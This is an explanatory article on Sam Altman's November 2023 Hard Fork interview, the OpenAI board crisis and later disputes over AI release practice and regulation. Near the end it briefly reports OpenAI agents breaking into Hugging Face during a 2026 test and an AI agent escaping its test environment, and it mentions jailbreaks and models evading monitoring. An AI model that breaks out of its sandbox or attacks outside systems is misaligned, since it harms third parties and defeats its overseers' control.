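# Sam Altman's Hard Fork interview of 15 November 2023 and the OpenAI board crisis

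## How the interview was recorded, overtaken by the firing and aired

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Wednesday 15 November 2023, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, hosts of the New York Times technology podcast *Hard Fork*, interviewed him for about an hour. They talked about how companies should release AI, how governments should regulate it and how researchers might make it safe. Two days later, OpenAI's board of directors fired him. Roose and Newton aired the recording uncut the following week, in the episode *Mayhem at OpenAI + Our Interview With Sam Altman* (The New York Times, 2023). Altman got his job back within two days of the episode's release.

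In the recording, Altman explains his approach to AI shortly before four of his fellow directors removed him. Neither he nor his interviewers seem to have known that this was about to happen.

### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted. OpenAI later said it had expected at the time to need about $10 billion. To raise money, its leaders created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on the share of profits that investors and employees could take. Microsoft later invested about $10 billion in cash and computing credits for a minority stake, and by October 2023 OpenAI was valued at $80 billion.

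This money bought no votes on the board. Fortune (2023) explained during the crisis that OpenAI's investors lacked the influence over strategy that investors usually get through governance rights or board seats. The directors of the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., had authority over everything, including the choice of chief executive. Their job was to advance the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

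Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but people use the term loosely. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) uses it to mean a "better-than-human" form of AI, which is a higher bar. Altman told Roose and Newton that the term was meaningless but used it anyway, and he was still using it in 2026, when he testified that OpenAI's founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". His complaint has some merit, but it is awkward coming from the head of an organisation whose directors took their whole mandate from a sentence containing the term.

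On the day of the interview the board had six members:

- Sam Altman, chief executive
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the chairman of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the independent directors and held no equity in OpenAI. OpenAI (2023) described the majority of the board as independent when it announced the firing. That was true of the four directors who remained afterwards, but half of the six who had sat until that morning were OpenAI executives.

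The board's size mattered because OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The investor Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd all resigned from the board during 2023, reducing it from nine members to six. Altman's opponents therefore needed four votes instead of five, and Sutskever and the three independent directors had those four.

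This arrangement lasted until October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit arm then became a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit holds ordinary shares.

### What the hour covered

On 6 November, nine days before the interview, Altman had announced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that users can build, at OpenAI's developer conference. He and the hosts discussed GPTs and OpenAI's habit of releasing AI early and in steps so that society has time to adapt. They also discussed what governments should regulate, and whether such rules would end up protecting the big companies. Altman also talked about research on how to control AI that is more capable than people, and about the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible.

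Nobody asked Altman about OpenAI's board or its nonprofit structure, and he offered no opinion on either in the recording. The interview is therefore not evidence of what he thought of the board that fired him.

It is easy to see why the hosts did not ask Altman about the balance of votes on OpenAI's nonprofit board. In their later prize entry, on the Online Journalism Awards' *Mayhem at OpenAI* page, the podcast's makers recall that people had celebrated OpenAI's rise almost universally until that week. A question about board votes would have seemed odd on Wednesday, but by Friday afternoon it was the main question people had.

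### From the firing to the broadcast

The directors told Altman he was fired by video call at about noon, Pacific time, on Friday 17 November. He was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix and had five to ten minutes' notice. Although Brockman chaired the board, he learned of the firing afterwards from Sutskever. The public announcement followed shortly.

The directors wrote in their announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. They gave no example. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and said Brockman would step down as chairman but stay at the company. Brockman resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, and the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor. Microsoft had received little warning, and its share price fell.

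Roose and Newton released an emergency episode that night. They had an hour of tape with Altman, recorded while he was still chief executive, and did not yet know what to do with it.

On Saturday 18 November The Verge reported that the directors were discussing Altman's return, and that they had agreed in principle to resign but had let a deadline pass. On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Meanwhile, the directors were looking for another chief executive. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, reportedly turned them down. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, refused to discuss a deal that could have merged the two firms. The directors settled on Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft hired Altman to lead a new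 AI team, which Brockman and the others who had left OpenAI were to join.

On Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days earlier, signed it and publicly apologised for his part. The investors, who had no formal say, were also pressing for Altman's return, and a share sale that would have valued the company at $86 billion was in doubt. The directors still had all the legal powers they had held on Friday, but these were of little use with almost the whole staff ready to resign.

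The interview came out in the middle of the crisis. The episode is dated 20 November in one podcast directory and 21 November in another, perhaps only because of time zones. It opens with an update on the weekend, followed by the interview. In the episode notes, The New York Times introduced Altman as "the former chief executive of OpenAI" and added, "Who knows what will happen next."

Roose and Newton decided to run the interview in full. They told listeners that the questions came from "Earth 1", meaning the world before the firing. Newton had offered Altman the chance to add something in light of what had happened since, but Altman had not answered. Running the full interview has helped later readers, because an edited version would have kept only the passages that seemed relevant to the firing that week, when hardly anyone outside the boardroom knew why Altman had been fired.

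The makers claim in their prize entry that the interview gave the audience special insight into how far Altman was "caught off guard", and they quote him saying "the future is gonna be great". He probably was, but the few minutes' notice he had on the Friday is better evidence of that than the tape. The tape is weak evidence because a chief executive who expected trouble from his board would be unlikely to tell two podcasters, and Altman was usually optimistic about technology in interviews.

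OpenAI reinstated Altman on 22 November. As part of the deal, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, along with the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation of his conduct. On 24 November the Times ran the interview again on its news podcast *The Daily*.

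### Where the later evidence comes from

Two lawyers from the firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation, which might have settled what the directors had meant by "not consistently candid". In March 2024 OpenAI announced their conclusion that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders don't have the findings behind that conclusion.

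Much of the rest comes from people who were directly involved. In May 2024 Toner gave a detailed public account of why she and her colleagues had acted. She had reason to defend the decision, since she had helped make it and lost her board seat over it, but she also knew first-hand what Altman had and had not told the directors.

The New Yorker followed in April 2026 with an investigation describing about seventy pages of internal messages, documents and photographs, which Sutskever and others had assembled at the board's request. The file is harder to dismiss as hindsight than anything a director has said since, but its compilers were building a case and chose what to include.

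The remaining source is the trial of a lawsuit that Musk brought in 2024 against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years and left its board in 2018. He accused the defendants of betraying a shared commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. His two main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had misused assets given for a charitable purpose. He wanted Altman removed from the board, the for-profit structure undone, and damages, reported as $134 billion or $150 billion, which he asked the court to direct to charity. OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit permanently, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control of it.

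*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026, and the trial lasted three weeks. The firing came up repeatedly, though the jury did not have to rule on it. Musk argued that he was reacting to the same deceptive conduct that the directors had noticed in 2023. AP reported that Toner and McCauley both testified about their decision to fire Altman. Court testimony carries some weight that a podcast appearance does not, because witnesses can be punished for lying and the other side's lawyers can question them.

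On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. They did not rule on the merits, as Goldman noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft. The trial therefore ended without a decision on whether Altman and Brockman had broken a commitment to Musk. The jury never had to decide whether Altman had been candid with his directors, so neither side can cite the outcome as a ruling on that question.

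In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk immediately announced, "I will be filing an appeal with the Ninth Circuit", the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder (2026) reported in its headline that Musk was already appealing, but in the article he only promises to. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because when the deadline ran out is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a finding of fact that has good evidence behind it. She thought there was "a substantial amount" of evidence for this one.

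According to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026), Musk's lawyers were still preparing the appeal on 26 May. They were also preparing for a possible second phase of the trial, which would cover claims, left aside in the first phase, that OpenAI had broken competition law.

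## Releasing AI in steps, and what the board was told about releases

In the interview, Altman defended OpenAI's early, stepwise releases, which the company calls iterative deployment. OpenAI also hopes to learn from how people use each system. Altman presented the practice as a safety policy, and he had a serious case for it, though critics sometimes treat the term as a euphemism for shipping products fast.

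### Altman's argument

Altman argued that developers should release AI early and in steps. Researchers can find out in private what a model does, but not how teachers, employers or courts will respond to it, because those people have not used it yet. Institutions also need time to adapt, and they can hardly begin before there is something to adapt to. He thought it would be worse for a company to build AGI in secret and release it to everyone at once, because society would then face the largest change without any practice on smaller ones.

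Altman had made much the same argument in February 2023, in an OpenAI essay called *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He also conceded there that the balance could shift, for instance if releases began to speed up an unsafe race between developers, and that OpenAI would then change its plans. He and his critics therefore agree that speeding up such a race, at least, would count against the policy, but they disagree about whether releases were already doing so by the time Roose and Newton interviewed him.

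Most of his examples came from OpenAI's record. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its strongest model at the time, in August 2022 but held it back for testing until March 2023. It launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5 on 30 November 2022, so the public used a less capable chatbot first. Altman also pointed to the schools that had banned ChatGPT and then lifted the bans, which fits his view that institutions adapt when given time.

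### How the steps worked in practice

The problem with the ChatGPT example is that the weaker model caused the shock. OpenAI's customers were already using GPT-3.5 widely in November 2022, but few people outside the industry had noticed. OpenAI then added a chat interface to a version of the model and announced the chatbot with little fuss, simply calling it a model that "interacts in a conversational way" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). ChatGPT became a massive hit within weeks and helped set off the boom in generative AI.

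Altman told the hosts that OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to be a hit, but not on that scale. This is good evidence for his claim that a laboratory cannot foresee how society will respond, since even the people who knew the model best misjudged the reaction. But it also counts against the idea of softening the shock by releasing weaker models first, because a developer who can't predict which releases will cause shocks can't space them out. OpenAI had planned its steps by capability, and a very small step produced an enormous public reaction.

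Altman could fairly reply that GPT-4 would have shaken people more if they hadn't used ChatGPT first. That is plausible, since ChatGPT had been public for three and a half months when GPT-4 came out, but nobody can check it.

He also seems too confident that a laboratory can find out what a model does. Users soon discovered jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a chatbot past its safety rules. This partly helps his case, because it gives developers another reason to learn from public use, but it also means that the public was doing some of the safety testing.

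OpenAI may also have released its products early to beat competitors. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens with the judgement that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between those two companies. In February 2023, Roose reported in The New York Times that some OpenAI executives feared a competitor would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and that staff got ChatGPT out in about two weeks. The executives also wanted feedback to help them improve GPT-4, which is much like iterative deployment as Altman describes it. Both motives probably played a part. Preparing society and beating competitors are usually both reasons to release early, so outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's record of early releases which mattered more.

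Later events have weakened the school example. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 and lifted the block in May, so that November it was reasonable to describe their response as panic followed by acceptance. But in September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on generative AI. New York announced a ban for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

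The new bans are consistent with the claim that institutions need time. They may suggest that more than three years was not enough, or that schools had adjusted to the chatbots of 2023 and then had to start again with much more capable ones. A ban limited to younger pupils might even be a considered judgement based on some experience, which would be a form of adaptation, though not the one Altman was describing. His argument includes no rule for how long a step should last; AI companies decided that, and schools had to keep up.

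### "Decoding Intentions" and the race after ChatGPT

In October 2023, a month before the interview, OpenAI director Toner criticised the ChatGPT launch in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she wrote with two co-authors and published through CSET, the Georgetown research centre where she works. The paper is mostly about how governments can tell whether a promise about AI is sincere. *Decoding Intentions* recommends looking for costly signals, meaning statements or actions that would harm the sender if it failed to follow through. For example, a company can tie its own hands by publicly committing to test its models. It can also take on what the paper calls installment costs, which fall due later instead of up front.

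Toner and her co-authors criticized OpenAI in a case study of companies that release language models. They credited it with publishing the GPT-4 system card, a document on the model's risks that researchers in the field had received well. But they thought the card had largely failed to signal a commitment to safety, because the success of ChatGPT, launched four months earlier, had overshadowed it. They contrasted this with Anthropic, which had delayed its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable one. They saw Anthropic as giving something up to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have spurred.

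This weakens Altman's comparison with AGI built in secret. Anthropic had found another option, which was to build a system, test it and decline to release it first. Altman's argument works against secrecy but gives little reason not to wait. Waiting, however, only works if somebody else goes first. If every laboratory had followed Anthropic's example, the public might not have used any chatbots until the models were much stronger. Still, if Toner and her co-authors were right about the corner-cutting, releases were already contributing to the kind of race that Altman had said would make OpenAI think again.

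In video testimony for *Musk v. Altman*, Toner recalled that Altman asked to speak with her and was "concerned about the content" of the paper while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating OpenAI (Local News Matters, 2026). The paper cited criticism of how easily users could jailbreak the company's products. A chief executive has some grounds for complaint when a director publishes such criticism during an investigation. But Toner wrote the paper in her research job, and her duty as a director was to the nonprofit's mission, not the company's public image. Axios (2023) noted press reports that the paper was one source of tension between Altman and the board.

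### What the directors knew about ChatGPT

Under iterative deployment, outsiders have to trust that somebody has checked each system before its release. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up an internal deployment safety board, separate from the board of directors, to review potentially risky models before users got them. The directors did not test models themselves and depended on Altman and his executives to tell them what OpenAI was about to release and whether the safety board had approved it.

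Toner's evidence on that point is damaging. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she told the podcast *The TED AI Show*, as Fortune (2024) reported. She gave the same account under oath two years later, according to the Daily Journal. Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT came out, supported her, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*, 2026).

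Both women must mean the board's outside members when they say "the board", since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors. Neither woman is a neutral witness, since Toner had her vote to fire Altman to defend, and Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But Zilis had left the board before the firing, so she had no vote to defend, and the two accounts agree on this question.

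Altman said in the week of the podcast that he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's new chairman, responded for the company that he was disappointed she "continues to revisit these issues". He did not deny in his statement that the outside directors had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter.

*Decoding Intentions* contains a better defence than either of these replies. OpenAI meant ChatGPT to be an inconspicuous "research preview" of a model already in wide circulation, and Toner and her co-authors thought this was presumably why it saw no need for the detailed safety testing it later did on GPT-4. An executive who saw the launch that way might not have thought to brief the directors. But Altman told Roose and Newton he had expected a hit, which weakens this defence.

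### GPT-4 and the deployment safety board

Altman gave GPT-4 as an example of restraint, but the model was in use outside OpenAI before its testing period ended. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023 and confirmed in March, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, that the chatbot had been running on that model. In a long conversation that Roose published in the Times, the chatbot told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

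In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of the deployment safety board. Roose reported this in the Times in June 2024, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. At the trial Toner also described learning that Microsoft had released a version without the safety board's approval. She said, "I was used to the board not being informed about things."

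Microsoft carried out the Indian release, so it would be unfair to count the release itself against Altman. The directors complained that nobody had told them about it. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), one of them learned of it from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

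If Hagey is right, this is worse than the silence over ChatGPT, because Altman gave the directors a false answer about a safety check. It also fits Toner's broader charge in 2024, summarised by PYMNTS, that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. OpenAI's reply was again Taylor's statement, in which he also said that WilmerHale's investigation had found that the firing was not based on concerns about product safety or security.

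That may well be true, but it does not answer her. If a chief executive misreports an approval, his directors learn that they cannot rely on his reports, even if the product turns out to be safe. McCauley said in her own testimony, which The Mendocino Voice (2026) covered, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

### GPT-4 Turbo

The case closest in time to the interview concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could take in longer texts. Altman announced it at the same developer conference as GPTs, nine days before he told Roose and Newton about OpenAI's careful approach.

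Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model, which press accounts identify as GPT-4 Turbo, to bypass the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the safety board, and that Altman told the directors it did not need one.

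These are two separate allegations. Murati was in a position to know what Altman said to her, but her evidence does not establish whether the review took place. The source on that question is Toner, who was not working inside the company.

Murati accused Altman of deceiving her at times and of setting executives against one another. Her account is hard to dismiss as an enemy's, because she also said that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully. Some caution is still warranted, since she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab.

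Altman may have believed that a cheaper variant of a model does not need a full new review, which is a defensible view, but that would not excuse telling a colleague that the lawyers had agreed if they had not. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit boards and a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a board could not accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely said that none was required, even if the model proved safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming their version of the facts. OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, but he hardly needed that knowledge to say that directors should receive accurate information.

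Toner testified that the safety board's procedures became "less slapdash" during her two years as a director, though she still thought the arrangement was fragile when she gave her deposition. She and Murati were complaining about honesty and procedure, not about a model that had hurt someone. But Altman's case for releasing in steps depends on the procedure, because without a reliable check before each release, the public is only getting the products early.

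### GPTs and agents

Altman told the hosts that he was "embarrassed" by GPTs, apparently because they could still do so little. According to reports that weekend, the same product had alarmed Sutskever and the board. A GPT was a chatbot with some standing instructions and a few uploaded documents, which was not very impressive as a product. But Altman had presented GPTs at the developer conference as a first step towards agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, so someone worried about where OpenAI was heading, and how fast, could still find them alarming.

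The reports were probably wrong about why the board fired Altman, though, or at most gave a small part of the reason. The directors acted eleven days after OpenAI introduced GPTs, but Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

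Altman was more guarded about stronger agents, and told the hosts that turning powerful ones loose on the internet would be a bad idea. By his reasoning, developers should first let people get used to agents that can do very little, and GPTs were such a step, though he found them embarrassing. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The critical campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* calls this a "rogue AI controversy".

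## Who should set the limits: governments, users or OpenAI's board

A company that releases AI in steps also decides how big the steps are. Altman told Roose and Newton that he did not want companies to decide this alone for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. He wanted governments to write rules for these models before one of them did serious damage. He did not want governments to regulate smaller companies or open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to run and modify.

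Altman had posted much the same on social media about two weeks earlier. In May 2023 he had proposed a much stronger rule than the one the hosts asked him about, telling a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to revoke those licences.

### The reporting rule and its threshold

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. According to the text in the Code of Federal Regulations, he told the Commerce Department to make developers of "dual-use foundation models" report to the government. They had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected the training process and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. The order did not require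 them to get permission to train or release a model.

Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and engineers usually count them in FLOP (floating-point operations).

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would therefore need

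6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is just over the line. Biden also required companies to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed the training run would take about twelve days, though real clusters rarely reach half their theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimated it at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. The rule was for the next generation of models, which is what Altman said he wanted.

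Altman still preferred to base duties on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as whether it can manipulate people's beliefs or help someone create a new biological agent. Computing power is only an indirect measure of danger, and a poor one if researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware. He had told senators in May that a compute threshold would be the easiest to set, but that it would have to change as algorithms improved.

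Nobody can evaluate a model's capabilities before it exists, but officials can estimate the compute for a training run in advance. Testers may also fail to bring out an ability the model has. It seems sensible to use compute to decide which models to test, and the results to decide what to do about them.

Biden's executive order already defined a dual-use foundation model partly by its abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, or evading human control through deception. The 10^26 figure was a placeholder, so Altman's disagreement with the order was smaller than it sounds.

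### The charge of regulatory capture

One objection the hosts raised was that AI models enable no harm that the internet does not already enable, so a reporting requirement does nothing for safety and only protects incumbents, who can afford the paperwork. Altman argued that much stronger models were coming and that governments should prepare for them. His case did not depend on the models of 2023 being dangerous.

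This was a reasonable answer, and the objection is weaker now. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says OpenAI's agents carried out more than 17,000 actions in a weekend during their attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, something a search engine can't do. The point about paperwork was weak even in 2023, since a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can afford to have someone fill in a report.

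The other objection came from Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, who had argued in October 2023 that large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction to get rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. He was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the established companies they were meant to restrain. Altman was an obvious target because he had signed a public statement in May that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

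Altman rejected the charge that he was seeking regulatory capture, mainly by pointing to his proposal to exempt small companies and open source. He was still answering it four months later in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, where he predicted that people like the investor Marc Andreessen would accuse him of it and added, "I'm just willing to be misunderstood there."

The exemption only partly answers Ng. It protects a start-up with a small model, but not a rival that wants to publish a frontier model openly, the kind of competitor OpenAI had most reason to fear. Still, if Ng was right, OpenAI would have pushed for strict rules whenever legislators were ready to pass them, but it mostly pushed against them.

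### What OpenAI did when legislators acted

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which was close to Altman's formula. It covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's sponsor that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Ng opposed the bill too.

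Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. One of his objections was that a rule based on model size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. Altman's complaint about compute thresholds was similar.

Kwon had a fair point about fifty states writing fifty different rules, but his alternative soon got weaker. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This also ended the federal reporting duty. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI, although he had suggested licensing to the same chamber two years earlier.

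California tried again that year with SB 53, a milder bill focused on transparency. It kept the 10^26 threshold and required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to federal or European arrangements. When Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmony with federal rules.

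Meanwhile, some OpenAI executives were working against regulation in other ways. In Fortune (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI calls OpenAI's latest policy paper "a real improvement" and praises its ideas on auditing and incident reporting. But he also points to Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for industry-friendly AI policy. Brockman is one of its major donors. Paying to influence legislation is better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want than a policy paper, though Brockman's donations are his own and do not show what Altman thinks.

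In June 2026 Trump signed an order that sets up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to frontier models (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He expressly ruled out using the order to create mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. Federal policy therefore matched what Altman had asked for in 2025 and excluded what he had asked for in 2023.

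### Limits measured by perplexity

By then Altman was moving back towards restraint. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international organisation that could coordinate action on AI, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Pachocki, who had resigned over the firing in 2023, was by now OpenAI's chief scientist. In the same essay, he and Altman made building an automated AI researcher a main goal, and thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They may be right that people will need such systems to solve the safety problem, but building them is also what is most likely to make a slowdown necessary.

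In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman backed him. OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month after an AI agent escaped from its test environment. On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

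They suggest using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. To compute it, researchers take the probability the model gave each token that actually came next, average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the loss, and raise e to the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower score. Researchers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text.

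Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the technical case a week earlier and published OpenAI's own figures, although they help its competitors. Perplexity has one clear advantage over the FLOP threshold in Biden's order: it falls when researchers find a way to train a better model with the same computing power, while the FLOP count stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

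Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Most importantly, perplexity does not capture what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

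Kaplan's second objection was that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to some correct tokens, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one.

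His third was that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that doesn't do what people intend. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

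These objections do not defeat the proposal. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining, and he wanted limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Larsen and his co-authors list further problems but still think a perplexity limit would be better than none. They worry more that companies would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force, then advance suddenly once it was loosened.

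The bigger gap is enforcement. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Altman has fairly consistently wanted rules for the strongest AI systems since 2023, when OpenAI also proposed an international body. His position has changed most on whether developers should need permission. He proposed licences in 2023, called mandatory approval disastrous in 2025, and by late 2026 wanted developers to prove their safeguards before going further, though he didn't say who would judge the proof. He could say that he always meant the rules to get stricter as models became more dangerous, which they had by 2026. That explains the 2026 change but not the one in 2025, when models were already much more capable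 than those he had wanted to license.

Altman has also changed his mind about measurement, at least in emphasis. In 2023 he preferred testing what a model can do to counting what went into it. Perplexity is somewhere between the two, and Kaplan's list of things to track is closer to Altman's 2023 view than Altman's new proposal is.

### Votes for users

Altman's answer in the interview included governments, but he also suggested that ChatGPT's users could vote on its values, meaning how it should behave on questions where people disagree. The idea is attractive because ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI could put the questions to all of them through the chatbot. But ChatGPT also affects people who don't use it, a majority can be unfair to a minority, and whoever writes the questions has a lot of influence over the answers.

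OpenAI has taken more modest steps. In 2023 it funded ten outside experiments in democratic input, and in 2025 it surveyed about a thousand people on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It changed some passages as a result, but the survey was a consultation, since OpenAI chose which suggestions to accept.

In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman warned against a future in which a few companies hold the power over superintelligence. The Decoder observed that he focused on giving everyone access rather than on competition between many providers, an approach that would leave OpenAI at the centre. In August he said that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). But access to a chatbot does not give people a say over the company that makes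 it.

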